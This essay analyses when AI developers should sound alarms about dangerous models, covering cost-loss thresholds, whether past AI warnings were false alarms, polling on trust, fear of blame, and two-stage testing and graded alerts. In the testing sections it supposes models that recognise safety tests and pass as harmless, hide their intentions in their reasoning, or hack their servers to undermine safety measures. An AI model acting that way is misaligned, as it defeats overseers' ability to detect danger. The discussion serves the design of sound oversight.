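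Roulston and Smith advise forecasters to publish probabilities and leave the decision to users. A forecaster who issues only a warning has to guess users' costs and their tolerance for false alarms. Bolton and Katok (2018) tested the two approaches in *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, using a 100-round game in which students could pay 75 tokens to avoid a possible loss of 100. When paying was the better choice, students who saw the probability paid 88 percent of the time, compared with 62 percent for those who saw only a recommendation. False alarms weakened both kinds of advice, but they weakened recommendations alone more. As in the road-salting experiment, the students got quick feedback, which AI developers lack.

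### Warning people who have less to lose

If a wolf attack is a hundred times worse than a needless run up the hill, it is worth accepting up to 99 false alarms to prevent one attack. By this reasoning, someone who has warned about several AI models without a disaster has done nothing wrong, and demanding that the first warning be right would lead to far too few warnings.

The arithmetic is correct, but it uses the shepherd's costs rather than those of the neighbours who have to respond. If an attack is only ten times as bad for them as a wasted trip, they should accept at most nine false alarms for each real wolf. If the shepherd gives 99, they will soon stop coming, even though every alarm was worthwhile by his own reckoning.

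The warner's best threshold therefore depends on two cost-loss ratios, the warner's (a) and the responders' (b), both adjusted for how much of the loss the response prevents. If responders see only whether an alarm sounded, they should heed it when the share of alarms that are correct is at least b. The warner should first find the score at which the probability of danger equals a. If the share of correct alarms above that score is at least b, the warner can use that score as the threshold. Otherwise, the warner should raise the threshold only until the share reaches b.

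In the earlier division of costs, responding served the developer's own interest only when the probability of danger reached 40 percent, compared with 2 percent for society as a whole. Suppose a safety team inside the company warns on society's behalf. It would prefer a threshold of −0.38, but only 14 percent of alarms at that threshold would be correct, so management would ignore them all. To get any response, the team has to raise the threshold to about 1.3, the same as with k at 1, although here nobody has become irrational or tired of alarms.

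The safety team could do better by changing management's incentives. A rule that stopped rivals from taking a delayed developer's customers lowered the developer's own threshold from 40 to 10 percent. Management would then heed alarms that are correct 14 percent of the time, and the team could return its alarm threshold to −0.38. Misses would fall from 42 to 3 percent of hard worlds.

Publishing the score can make things worse when interests differ this much. If management saw each score, it would act only on those above 1.94, where the chance of danger exceeds 40 percent. It would ignore the weaker alarms and so miss two-thirds of hard worlds instead of 42 percent. A safety team therefore has a motive to report only "alarm" or "no alarm", against Roulston and Smith's advice. Withholding scores is risky, though, because managers who found out would probably trust the team less.

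### False alarms in an easy world and a hard one

The formula with k treats alarms as a long series drawn from a mix of easy and hard worlds. That suits tornado warnings, but advanced AI models probably all share one world, either easy or hard, so people will see that world's alarm record rather than an average across both kinds.

If alignment is easy, trust in alarms about it will fall, but this won't weaken protection against misaligned AI, because no later alarm will require a response. Ignoring those alarms would even save the effort of responding. The loss of trust matters only if it spreads to warnings about other dangers. Terrorists could still use AI to make a biological weapon even if ordinary alignment methods worked perfectly, and a minister may not distinguish a company's warning about that from its alarms about alignment.

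In a hard world, premature alarms are what use up trust. Scott Alexander's *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument* compares them to a doctor's warnings about an experimental drug. The doctor advises against taking 100 milligrams because nobody knows whether it is safe, and the patient takes it without harm. If the patient keeps raising the dose and the doctor keeps objecting, the doctor will be wrong every time until a dose causes harm, and by then the patient will have stopped listening. Taking a dose without harm is good evidence that the same dose is safe, but much weaker evidence that twice as much is.

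Suppose one of the next five models will be dangerous, with each equally likely, and a developer's trigger fires on every model up to and including that one. If each false alarm reduces the chance of a response to later alarms by ten percentage points, the chance of a response to the dangerous model is 100 percent if it comes first and 60 percent if it comes fifth. The average across the five positions is 80 percent.

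An alternative is to save all the credibility for a single alarm. Under the usual assumptions, this does better only if the developer can identify the dangerous model in advance about three-quarters of the time, whereas a blind guess would be right one time in five. If each premature alarm halves the chance of a response, the developer needs to be right only a little over a third of the time. A single alarm is therefore better only if the audience loses trust very quickly after false alarms, or if a test can already distinguish the dangerous model from its predecessors.

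### When to save credibility for later

Some people who expect a hard world still want to delay a pause. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, the researcher Carl Shulman argues that a pause would achieve much more later, when AI might be able to hack the servers it runs on and undermine its developers' safety measures. Clear evidence of such abilities would also create more political momentum for a pause. Shulman worries that pausing early, especially voluntarily, would give up the chance to pause then.

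A warner can test this argument with a version of the cost-loss rule that covers two periods. Let q be the probability that the present model is dangerous. If it is not, let s be the probability that a later model will be, and let d be the fall in the chance of a later response after a false alarm now. Assume that people would heed the first alarm. Warning now gains qeL − C on average. It also puts at risk K = s × d × (eL − C), the expected later saving that a false alarm would destroy. The warner should speak now when:

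q > (C + K) / (eL + K)

If K is zero, this is the ordinary rule. The table shows how far credibility raises the required probability above 2 percent.

| Chance that a later model is dangerous | Later response falls by 5 points | By 20 points | By 50 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (an easy world) | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 10% | 2.5% | 3.9% | 6.6% |
| 50% | 4.3% | 10.7% | 21% |
| 90% | 6.1% | 17% | 32% |

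Holding back a warning to save credibility can therefore be rational, but mainly for someone who is almost sure that danger is coming, doubts that it has arrived, and expects listeners to punish an error severely. A sceptic who thinks alignment is probably easy has little reason to object that false alarms will use up trust, because they expect to need hardly any of it.

Shulman's claim about timing affects K. In the middle of the table, where the required probability is 10.7 percent, both responses prevent half of the loss. If the later response would prevent 90 percent, the required probability rises to 17 percent. If it would prevent only a quarter because it came too late, the required probability falls to 6.5 percent. *Warning Systems in Risk Management* (Paté-Cornell, 1986) presents an early model of alarms with this kind of trade-off, weighing people's memory of past false alerts against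 the time a warning gives them to act. Paté-Cornell's *On Signals, Response, and Risk Mitigation* gives the example of a smoke alarm, which people may switch off if it is too sensitive, but which may sound only once the fire is out of control if it is less sensitive. Halting AI development across several companies or countries would take much longer than leaving a house, which is a reason to warn earlier.

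A premature alarm can leave safeguards in place and provide practice in shutting down a training run, and these benefits can offset the lost trust. If they equal the loss, d is effectively zero and the required probability returns to 2 percent. If they exceed it, the developer should warn at a probability below 2 percent.

Hubinger (2022), in *AI coordination needs clear wins*, goes further and disputes that people use up their influence by exercising it. He cites research on political capital according to which people who use their influence successfully gain more of it. If so, an early pause could make a later one easier. The argument is plausible for a pause that people come to regard as worthwhile. It is weaker for an alarm that everyone heeded and later judged to be a mistake, because the person who raised it got their way but did not obviously succeed.

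The economics paper *Timing of Predictions in Dynamic Cheap Talk* (Smirnov and Starkov, 2026) models how reputation affects when forecasters make predictions. Real experts gradually learn how an event will turn out, while "quacks" can only guess. Any prediction lowers the forecaster's reputation until the event, because it might be a quack's guess, while silence slowly raises it. Forecasters who make correct early predictions end up with the highest reputation. This supports the idea that silence preserves credibility, but it also shows why a warner might stay silent for selfish reasons. The experts in the paper speak only when they are certain, so one wrong prediction reveals a forecaster as a quack. People who judged AI warnings that way would dismiss an honest warner who reported a 14 percent chance of danger if the AI model turned out to be harmless, as it usually would.

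Part of Shulman's concern is about a developer's lead over its competitors, not trust. A developer that pauses alone loses some of that lead, even if the alarm was correct and everyone admires the decision. It should save long unilateral pauses for the models where they would achieve the most. The concern doesn't justify withholding a warning or delaying better logging, because warnings and logging use up almost none of the lead.

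## Whether early AI warnings have cost political trust

Whether people should hold back a warning now to protect their credibility later depends on how much a false alarm weakens the response to the next warning. Some critics think false alarms about AI have already weakened that response. They say that advocates of stronger precautions have been predicting disaster since 2019, that the disasters have not come, and that the public and politicians have stopped listening. But the warnings may not have failed, and people may still be listening.

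### Five alleged false alarms

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write a few plausible paragraphs, but published only a small version. The company worried that people would use the full model to produce fake news, impersonate others and automate spam. It called the decision an experiment and admitted that it might be wrong. Many people remember only that OpenAI thought GPT-2 "too dangerous to release", as if it had feared a catastrophe. OpenAI released larger versions in stages and the full model that November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse.

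OpenAI's warning about GPT-2 could be tested because OpenAI named specific misuses and then looked for them. The warning was wrong about GPT-2, but people later used stronger models for both spam and propaganda, so it was premature.

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories gave no date for a disaster and did not claim that GPT-4's immediate successors would cause one. They asked for a precautionary default, under which developers would continue only once they were confident that they could manage the risks. Nobody paused, and critics cite the letter as a failed prediction because much stronger models followed without a catastrophe. But nothing that has happened since could have proved the signatories wrong,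 so the letter can't fairly be called a false alarm, though it is also less informative as a warning.

Some early warnings about chatbots and biological weapons were more specific. In a 2023 classroom exercise at MIT, students without scientific training took no more than an hour to get chatbots to name possible pandemic viruses and describe ways to obtain them. But the exercise had no comparison group. When RAND made such a comparison, teams planning an imaginary attack did about as well with the internet alone as with both the internet and a chatbot. In OpenAI's own trial, GPT-4 gave at most a mild benefit. Claims that the chatbots of 2023 gave amateurs serious help were probably wrong.

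In July 2023, Amodei told a Senate subcommittee that there was a substantial risk that AI would supply the missing steps of a biological attack within two to three years, enabling many more people to carry one out. By July 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had both strengthened their safeguards because they could no longer rule out that their models had this ability, but neither had shown that they did. There had been no known attack of this kind, and it was still unclear whether the forecast had come true.

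SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to write safety plans for models that cost more than $100 million to train, and to be able to shut those models down. The state could have sued a developer whose negligence led to mass casualties or to damage above $500 million. Supporters argued that such harms were possible but did not claim that they would happen by a given year. Opponents predicted that the bill would drive AI companies out of California and cripple freely available models. Because of the veto, nobody could test those predictions either.

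The most recent case is Anthropic's Mythos. TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the company gave a preview of the model to about 150 organisations instead of releasing it. Anthropic feared that the model would help people carry out cyberattacks. In June, it released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone. To a critic, this looks like GPT-2 again, with a company calling its product dangerous, gaining publicity and selling it two months later.

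That version leaves out the restrictions on Fable 5. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic blocks the model's answers in high-risk areas such as biology and cybersecurity, and a weaker model usually answers instead. Access to Mythos without these limits remained restricted. The warning about Mythos's hacking skills was specific enough for testers to check at once, and it does not appear to have been wrong. Within five months, OpenAI's tests found Critical hacking ability in Astra, so a danger of this kind was close in the spring of 2026. It is harder to say whether criminals would have done much damage with an unrestricted Mythos, because Anthropic never gave them access to it.

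| Warning | What the warners meant | How critics remember it | Could it have failed by now? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | People might use it for fake news, impersonation and spam | The model was too dangerous to release | Yes | Premature |
| Pause letter, 2023 | Developers should wait until they can manage the risks | The next models would bring disaster | No | Unresolved |
| Chatbots and bioweapons, 2023 | Chatbots already help amateurs, or may do so within three years | AI-made plagues were imminent | Yes | Probably wrong about the models of 2023, unresolved for later ones |
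| SB 1047, 2024 | Developers should prepare for a possible catastrophe | Disaster would follow without the bill | No | About a possible harm, unresolved |
| Mythos, 2026 | Its hacking skills make an open release unsafe | It was a publicity stunt | Yes | Probably right about the skills, untested on the harm |

### The critics' best case

Kevin Roose, a *New York Times* columnist, said in December 2024 that safety advocates had a "crying wolf problem", because companies keep releasing models and the world hasn't ended. Around the same time, a supporter of AI safety work asked Twitter users for specific predictions of an AI catastrophe that had since failed. Nobody supplied one that met this standard. This is weak evidence that no such predictions exist, because fewer than 10,000 people saw the request and many of them probably sympathised with the person asking.

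The search did find thresholds that now look far too low. In 2023, the Future Society, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, proposed strict rules for general-purpose models trained with between 10²³ and 10²⁶ operations, because it thought badly misaligned models of that size might threaten human existence. Developers would have had to accept outside audits and stop work on any model they could not prove "absolutely trustworthy". Meta had already released Llama 2 for anyone to download, and its largest version used more than 10²³ operations. It caused no harm of the kind the Future Society feared.

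Defenders reply that proposing a rule is not the same as predicting a disaster. This is right for any single model, since a response can be worthwhile at a 2 percent chance of danger. But a long series of models without a catastrophe does count against high estimates of the risk. If each of 20 models had an independent 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, there would still be a 36 percent chance that none did. If each had a 20 percent chance, there would be only about a 1 percent chance that none did, so 20 models without a catastrophe would be strong evidence that an advocate's 20 percent estimate was too high.

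Critics are also right to distrust forecasts that can't be proven wrong. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest and most pessimistic writers on AI risk, has repeatedly refused to say when he expects disaster. That may be honest, but it means outsiders can't check his forecast as the years pass. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, said in 2023 that he expected AI to become smarter than people within 5 to 20 years. That range runs from 2028 to 2043, so critics who already count his forecast as a false alarm are judging it too early.

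Early fears about trains and electricity are a poor comparison for warnings about AI. The investor Sarah Guo has said that people thought everything from trains to electricity would end the world, but few if any experts expected either technology to wipe out humanity. Victorian doctors worried that railway travel caused insanity, and New Yorkers feared electrocution from overhead wires. The millennium bug, a fault in how older computers stored dates, is a more useful comparison. Many people remember it as a false alarm because little went wrong on January 1, 2000, but programmers had spent years repairing the fault.

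### Whether the warnings serve the companies

Many critics doubt the motives of people who warn about AI more than the accuracy of the warnings. In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, Jones (2026) uses the term "criti-hype" for self-criticism that advertises a product's power. Jones complains that journalists repeat figures such as a 10 percent chance of extinction without asking for evidence. Jones also thinks citizens no longer know what to believe.

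The companies do have something to gain from warning about AI. ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) notes that both were preparing to sell shares to the public when their chief executives called for regulation in September, shortly before the midterm elections. Proposing the rules could also help the companies shape how governments regulate them. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, argues that talk of extinction distracts from present harms, including the use of AI in weapons that already kill people. Critics also say that costly safety rules would protect large companies from smaller rivals.

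Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, calls all of these stories clearly false. He points out that researchers outside the companies are worried too. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics with no company affiliation, over half saw at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. Amodei was discussing the danger in 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed and when he did not work in technology.

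Some people who warn about AI have also given up money. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives", resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, two months before he would have received his shares. *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026) reports that several colleagues supported him publicly. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent.

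Alexander gives strong evidence against the idea that companies invented the danger to sell their products. The evidence is weaker against Shoker's criticism, because a company can sincerely believe a warning and still choose when and how forcefully to repeat it. Sincere people can also be wrong. Financial interests can't settle who is right, because people on both sides have them. Yann LeCun, for example, who shared computing's highest award with Hinton, isn't worried about extinction and runs an AI company worth $3 billion.

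Likelihood ratios offer a sensible way to decide how much to discount a company's warning. Suppose a company would warn in 90 percent of cases where its model was dangerous, but also in 50 percent of cases where it was harmless, because warnings attract customers. Its warning would have a likelihood ratio of 1.8 (90 divided by 50) and would raise a listener's estimate of the danger from 10 percent to about 17 percent. A warning from a tester who was just as likely to detect real danger, but raised false alarms in only 10 percent of harmless cases, would raise the estimate to 50 percent. Newton (2026) reaches a similar view without the arithmetic in *The AI warnings are coming from inside the lab*, calling the companies "lousy messengers" whom it would be foolish to ignore.

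A company can also lose trust by acting as though it does not believe its own warnings. In November 2026, the Center for AI Safety, which campaigns against catastrophic AI risk, joined other critics in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company*, objecting that Anthropic warns about AI that improves itself while racing to build it first. These critics take the warning seriously, and their complaint does not depend on any of Anthropic's alarms having been false.

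### What the public believes

Polls from autumn 2026 found widespread concern about AI, rather than the disbelief we would expect if false alarms had used up the public's trust. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) reports that 73 percent of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) describes an AP-NORC poll in which 64 percent thought AI was developing too fast and 8 percent too slowly. About 8 in 10 thought it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control.

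Concern does not seem to have faded since the warnings of 2023. In August of that year, 75 percent of Democrats and 78 percent of Republicans believed that AI could someday threaten humanity's existence, according to WIOD's *Poll* (2023). Its wording differs too much from Quinnipiac's to measure a trend, but three years without a catastrophe did not lead most people to dismiss the danger. In 2023, some supporters of AI safety feared that the year's warnings would look silly by 2028 and embarrass the politicians who had backed them, but the public has not reacted that way so far.

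The louder warnings of September 2026 may not have changed many minds either. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) shows that 63 percent already held that view in February. YouGov (2026) found 71 percent in early May. October's 64 percent is in the same range, allowing for differences in the answer options the pollsters offered. The warnings may have made people more worried without changing how fast they think AI is advancing, but there is no sign of a backlash.

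People can believe a warning without trusting the person who gives it. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74 percent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and almost exactly the same share were concerned about human survival. But in a Politico poll reported in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026), only 26 percent thought AI leaders were warning of extinction as a marketing stunt. If both polls are accurate, roughly half of Americans distrust these leaders but don't consider their warnings a stunt.

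These figures don't show whether false alarms caused the distrust. People may distrust AI leaders because they fear for their jobs or dislike data centres. The distrust also extends to the government. The University of Georgia's *Pew Study Finds Americans Fear AI’s Societal Impact* reports Pew's 2026 figures: 67 percent had little or no confidence that the government could regulate AI, and 59 percent had little or no confidence that companies would develop it responsibly. A pollster could measure the cry-wolf effect by asking the same people about their trust before and after a warning failed, but none of these polls did.

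Support for a response is also less firm than general concern. In 2025, just under two-thirds of Americans supported an immediate pause until developers had proved that advanced AI was safe, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025), which had organised the pause letter. In the Politico poll, 48 percent agreed that AI was advanced enough to pause development. When Quinnipiac offered several options, 30 percent wanted developers to stop until someone could evaluate safety and 47 percent preferred to slow down. Support evidently depends heavily on how the question is worded. People can also tell a pollster that they support a pause without giving anything up, so these answers are weaker evidence of support than their behaviour would be if a pause raised prices or eliminated jobs.

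### Trust among officials

A developer that wants a national or international response needs officials to act, and officials' views have changed more than the public's. In November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration at Bletchley Park in England that accepted the possibility of catastrophic harm from AI. In February 2025, the American vice-president, JD Vance, told a summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute the same month. This is the best evidence for a cry-wolf effect among officials, because their interest fell after two years in which the feared catastrophe did not happen. But the United States had also changed its government, and both countries wanted AI investment, which could explain the shift even if no prediction had failed.

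President Trump has rejected the warnings more explicitly. *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) reports that he called fears of an AI takeover a hoax on September 14, 2026. He asked why company bosses would seek rules that could cripple their businesses, and argued that a slowdown would waste America's lead over China. David Sacks, who advises him on AI, has blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex". A senior Pentagon official also rejected Coxon's warning.

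Trump is clearly unwilling to act on these warnings, but there is little sign that earlier false alarms are the reason. He put AI risk in the same category as climate change and the investigation into Russian election interference, and Basu notes that he has favoured rapid AI development from the start. He would probably have said much the same if OpenAI had released GPT-2 without warning of its risks. The charge that the warnings are marketing seems to matter more than the record of predictions, since both Trump and Sacks question the motives of those giving them. Euronews' *Enter the hoax buster* (2026) contrasts his dismissal with concern in Europe and China, where officials had heard the same warnings.

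Trump's administration has responded to some AI dangers. A federal agency, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tests some companies' models. In June, before it dismissed a general warning about extinction, the administration forced Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline over one weakness, which it heard about through Amazon. Officials may find a specific danger easier to believe, or they may trust a customer more than a developer.

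Later laws are another measure of whether the warnings cost trust. If SB 1047's supporters had lost credibility in California, we would expect the state's politicians to be less willing to regulate AI afterwards. Governor Newsom's veto message agreed that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. A year later, he signed SB 53, a narrower law from the same senator that requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. In July 2025, the US Senate voted 99 to 1 against a proposal to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. Senators had many reasons for that vote, including child safety, so it doesn't prove that they trusted warnings about catastrophe. But the vote would be surprising if politicians had generally lost interest in AI's dangers.

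Congress has been much less active, even though 86 percent of the people Quinnipiac polled supported independent safety standards for AI companies. Competition with China, the economic benefits of AI and opposition from the president are enough to explain this gap between what voters want and what the law requires. Weak evidence may also contribute, since Anthropic itself has said it failed to persuade others because its test results were in doubt. But officials who find the current evidence unconvincing are not necessarily reacting to earlier mistaken warnings.

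### Why people withhold warnings

Even if past warnings have done little damage to trust, the fear of losing it can discourage people from giving warnings. *Crying wolf* (Caviola, Coleman and colleagues, 2024) tested this in ten studies with 5,342 participants. In the first, 397 Americans imagined being experts who saw a 5 percent chance that an extremely dangerous virus would emerge within three years. They could recommend spending $10 billion on a vaccine, but the money would be wasted if the virus never emerged. On a seven-point scale, people who would be named rated their willingness to warn at 4.56, compared with 5.25 for those who could stay anonymous. The named group was also more concerned about blame (4.12 against 2.90).

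Later studies separated fear of warning in general from fear of warning about unlikely events. In each comparison below, the unlikely risk was also the more severe one.

| Participants | Imagined situation | Unlikely, severe risk | Likely, smaller risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 539 Americans | Paying a quarter of a month's income to warn anonymously about a storm | Willingness to pay: 3.67 | Willingness to pay: 3.24 |
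| 498 elected local officials | Warning the public about lost revenue in a newspaper | Stronger preference for anonymity | Weaker preference for anonymity |
| 500 AI researchers | Warning society and the government about a risk from advanced AI | Fear of criticism: 3.56 | Fear of criticism: 2.96 |

The storm had either a 1 percent chance of killing 100 million people or a 99 percent chance of killing 1 million. The expected number of deaths was almost the same, so the difference can't come from believing that one storm mattered much more. The chance of looking foolish did differ, because a warning about the unlikely storm would appear mistaken 99 times out of 100, however well founded it was.

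People who issue warnings have reason to fear blame if the danger does not occur. Outcome bias is judging a decision by how it turned out instead of by what was known at the time. Someone who pays $1 for a one-in-six chance of winning $10 has made a good bet, even though they will usually lose. Caviola and colleagues found that people considered a warning less justified when the danger did not occur, and that judges and lawyers showed the same bias. That is troubling because courts may have to decide whether a developer or an official acted reasonably.

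These effects are modest and come from imagined situations. The average participant in the virus study leaned towards warning even under their own name. All participants were also assured that decision-makers would take the warning seriously, whereas a real anonymous warning is easier to ignore. The studies are better evidence for the direction of the effect than for how many real warnings people withhold.

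Even a modest fear of blame can matter when a trigger depends on one person's judgment. Suppose the person deciding on the alarm in the worked example treats the blame for a false alarm as four times as costly as the response. That person would raise the alarm only when the probability of danger exceeded about 9 percent, instead of 2 percent. The threshold would rise from −0.38 to about 0.69, and the share of hard worlds missed would rise from 3 to 21 percent. The expected cost to society would be about 6.3, which is worse than always responding. Adding equal blame for staying silent before a disaster would lower the 9 percent only to 8.6 percent. In practice, the person would be blamed less for silence, because many people can share that blame.

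### Whether there are too few warnings

General warnings about AI were common in autumn 2026. Coxon's post had more than 150 million views, and the heads of the leading companies were describing the danger at the United Nations. Caviola and colleagues found that people were much more willing to warn about an unlikely, large-scale risk if others had done so first, since they would not have to take the blame alone. This helps to explain why warnings were so common. Hinton's departure from Google in 2023 to speak about the danger probably made it easier for others to follow.

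An engineer who warns that a particular model may be dangerous, or that a test should stop today, takes much more personal risk than someone who signs a general statement that AI might someday be catastrophic. If the model turns out to be harmless, colleagues will know who was wrong and how much the delay hurt the project. Thousands of signatories share the blame for a general statement, and nobody can refute it for years. Fear of false alarms therefore gives people a reason to make vague warnings and to withhold the detailed ones that a developer could act on.

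It probably produces too few warnings of this detailed kind, although the evidence is indirect because nobody can count the warnings people chose not to give. Another of the studies suggests that warners can reduce the risk to themselves by stating the odds. When a danger failed to appear, participants trusted a warner more and blamed them less if they had said from the start that it was unlikely but worth preparing for. An engineer who reports a 5 percent chance of danger is easier to defend later than one who only calls the model dangerous. The developer also needs that number to decide whether to respond.

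## Designing alarms whose errors are cheap

An engineer who sees a 5 percent chance of danger will report it more readily if the report leads to a week's delay than if it stops a project for months. In the worked example so far, every alarm has set off the full response, however weak the evidence. A developer can reduce the harm from errors by taking a small precaution at once and waiting for better evidence before starting the full response.

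### Testing in two stages

Suppose the test in the worked example becomes a screening test, and a score above −0.38 now starts only a hold, a short pause with a loss of 0.1 instead of 1. During the hold, staff run a follow-up test that better distinguishes the two worlds. Its scores average 0 in an easy world and 2.5 in a hard one, compared with 0 and 1.5 for the screening test. The two tests make independent errors.

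After a screening alarm, the probability of a hard world is 14 percent, or odds of about 1 to 6. The full response is worthwhile when that probability is above 2 percent, or odds of 1 to 49. The developer can therefore skip the full response only if the follow-up result is at least eight times as likely in an easy world as in a hard one. In this example, that means a follow-up score below about 0.41.

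In an easy world, the screening test fires 65 percent of the time, and the follow-up test confirms 34 percent of those alarms. The developer therefore makes the full response in 22 percent of easy worlds (0.65 × 0.34). In a hard world, the screening test fires 97 percent of the time and the follow-up confirms 98 percent of those alarms, so the developer makes the full response in about 95 percent of hard worlds and misses the other 5 percent.

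| | Screening test alone | Hold and follow-up test |
|---|---|---|
| Full responses in easy worlds | 65% | 22% |
| Hard worlds missed | 3% | 5% |
| Cost of holds | 0 | 0.07 |
| Cost of full responses | 0.68 | 0.29 |
| Loss despite responding | 4.85 | 4.76 |
| Loss without a response | 0.30 | 0.48 |
| Total expected cost | 5.83 | 5.60 |

The developer's expected cost from full responses falls by 0.39, while holds add 0.07 and the extra misses add 0.09. About a third of its full responses are now correct, up from one in seven, which matters more if false alarms reduce trust. In the earlier model of lost trust, with k at 0.5, the best single threshold gave an expected cost of 7.6. Two stages reduce that to 7.1 if staff treat holds as routine and carry out all of them.

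The screening threshold could be lower still, because −0.38 was the best value for a response that costs ten times as much as the hold. At −1, the developer would hold the model in 84 percent of easy worlds, misses would fall back to 3 percent and the expected cost would be 5.56. Giving every model both tests and weighing the scores together would lower the expected cost to 5.47, so there is little need to select which models to hold when a hold costs so little. Selection is more useful when the danger is rarer. With a prior of 1 percent, the expected cost is 0.81 for the screening test alone, 0.71 for giving every model both tests, and 0.69 for two stages with suitable thresholds.

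### When a follow-up test adds little

The gain from adding a follow-up test depends on the two tests failing in different cases. Suppose, as before, that in one in ten hard worlds the model recognises the screening test and scores as a harmless model would. With the screening test alone, the expected loss is 5.99. If the follow-up test still works on such a model, using both tests lowers the expected loss to 5.76, which preserves the full gain. If the model recognises both tests, the developer misses 12 percent of hard worlds and the expected loss is 5.96, hardly better than always responding.

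The follow-up test should therefore use a different kind of evidence. If the screening test measures behaviour, the follow-up could examine the model's internal activity. The model's written reasoning may be less independent than it seems, because a model that hides its intentions in both its behaviour and its reasoning could pass both tests. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) notes that research by Anthropic and others has found that this reasoning doesn't always reflect a model's motives. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had designed its training to make models less likely to hide their intentions in their reasoning.

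A long hold can also make two stages worse than the screening test alone. This happens once the average loss from a hold exceeds about 0.44, which is a little over four weeks if each week adds a loss of 0.1. Anthropic's laboratory trial of biological risk would have been too slow to meet this limit.

People are also less likely to ignore an alarm if they can check it. *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) reports four experiments with 256 people. When participants had no way to check and at most half of the alarms were correct, most of them left many alarms unanswered. Access to the underlying data greatly reduced this cry-wolf effect, even when checking took more effort. The result depended on how much other work people had, so a developer should not give the follow-up test to a team that is already fully occupied.

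### What people do with more alarm levels

A graded alarm can also show how likely the danger is. Engineers call this a likelihood alarm system. A red alarm might mean that a fault is probable, and a yellow warning that one is possible. Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk, in *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, tested the idea on 44 students running a simulated chemical plant. An automatic system checked 100 containers, about 30 percent of them faulty. The students had five seconds to decide whether to repair each container, while also doing a separate arithmetic task. Every version of the system gave 68 alerts, divided into one, two or three levels depending on the version.

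| Alert levels | Colour | Alerts | Share that were correct | Alerts students acted on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Red | 68 | 43% | 38 |
| Two | Red | 16 | 88% | 16 |
| | Yellow | 52 | 29% | 12 |
| Three | Red | 16 | 88% | 16 |
| | Amber | 18 | 50% | 12 |
| | Yellow | 34 | 18% | 1 |

Students made the most wrong decisions with one alarm level and the fewest with three. The improvement came from fewer needless repairs, but the number of missed faults did not differ significantly. Wiczorek and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that found a similar pattern with two levels. Its participants acted on 99 percent of red alarms and 31 percent of yellow warnings, compared with about 70 percent of alarms from a one-level system.

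With three levels, the students seemed to treat yellow as green, which would make the extra level useless. In *Do we really need more stages?*, Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey tested this by adding a system with a single alarm that sounded only where the three-level system would have shown amber or red. Participants missed fewer faults with this system than with any of the others. The alarm failed to sound for more faults, but participants acted on it every time it did sound, which more than made up for this. With three levels, 10 of 14 participants ignored nearly all the yellow warnings. Going from two alert levels to three brought no significant improvement this time.

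Whether these results favor fewer levels and a higher threshold depends on the payoffs. In both experiments, participants lost two points for a needless repair and two for a missed fault, so a repair was worthwhile only if the container was more likely than not to be faulty. Under the cost-loss rule, they were right to ignore warnings that had an 18 percent chance of being correct. In the worked example, where the full response is worthwhile at a probability of 2 percent, ignoring such a warning would be a serious mistake.

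Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, found that aircraft warnings with three levels were no better than those with two. However, the levels indicated how far apart the aircraft were, which is not quite the same as how likely a conflict was. Wickens and Colcombe also concluded that some extra false alarms were justified, because systems prone to misses appeared to harm performance. Together, the experiments favour a few levels, each calling for a different action.

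### When to give an instruction and when to give a probability

The wording of an alarm also matters. In Bolton and Katok's cost-loss game, students could pay for protection against a possible loss of 100 tokens. Protection cost 75 tokens for some students and 25 for others. All the students knew that the loss would occur in half of the rounds on average, and some also received a forecast for each round. The table shows how often they made the choice that was better on average.

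| The better choice | No forecast | Recommendation only | Probability only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay 75 tokens for protection | 22% | 62% | 88% | 82% |
| Don't pay 75 tokens | 77% | 86% | 81% | 83% |
| Pay 25 tokens for protection | 70% | 87% | 78% | 83% |
| Don't pay 25 tokens | 28% | 68% | 94% | 91% |

Recommendations worked best when they told students to do what they would normally have done. When protection cost 25 tokens, paying was the sensible habit, and a recommendation alone kept more students to that habit than a probability did. The probability was much more persuasive when protection cost 75 tokens and paying meant breaking from habit. Giving both was almost as effective as giving the probability alone (82 versus 88 percent, a difference that was not statistically significant).

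This suggests that an AI trigger should give a plain instruction when the response is a routine hold, and a probability with a recommendation when the response is unusual and expensive, such as halting a training run. The effect may be weaker for AI than in this game or the road-salting study, because feedback is slower.

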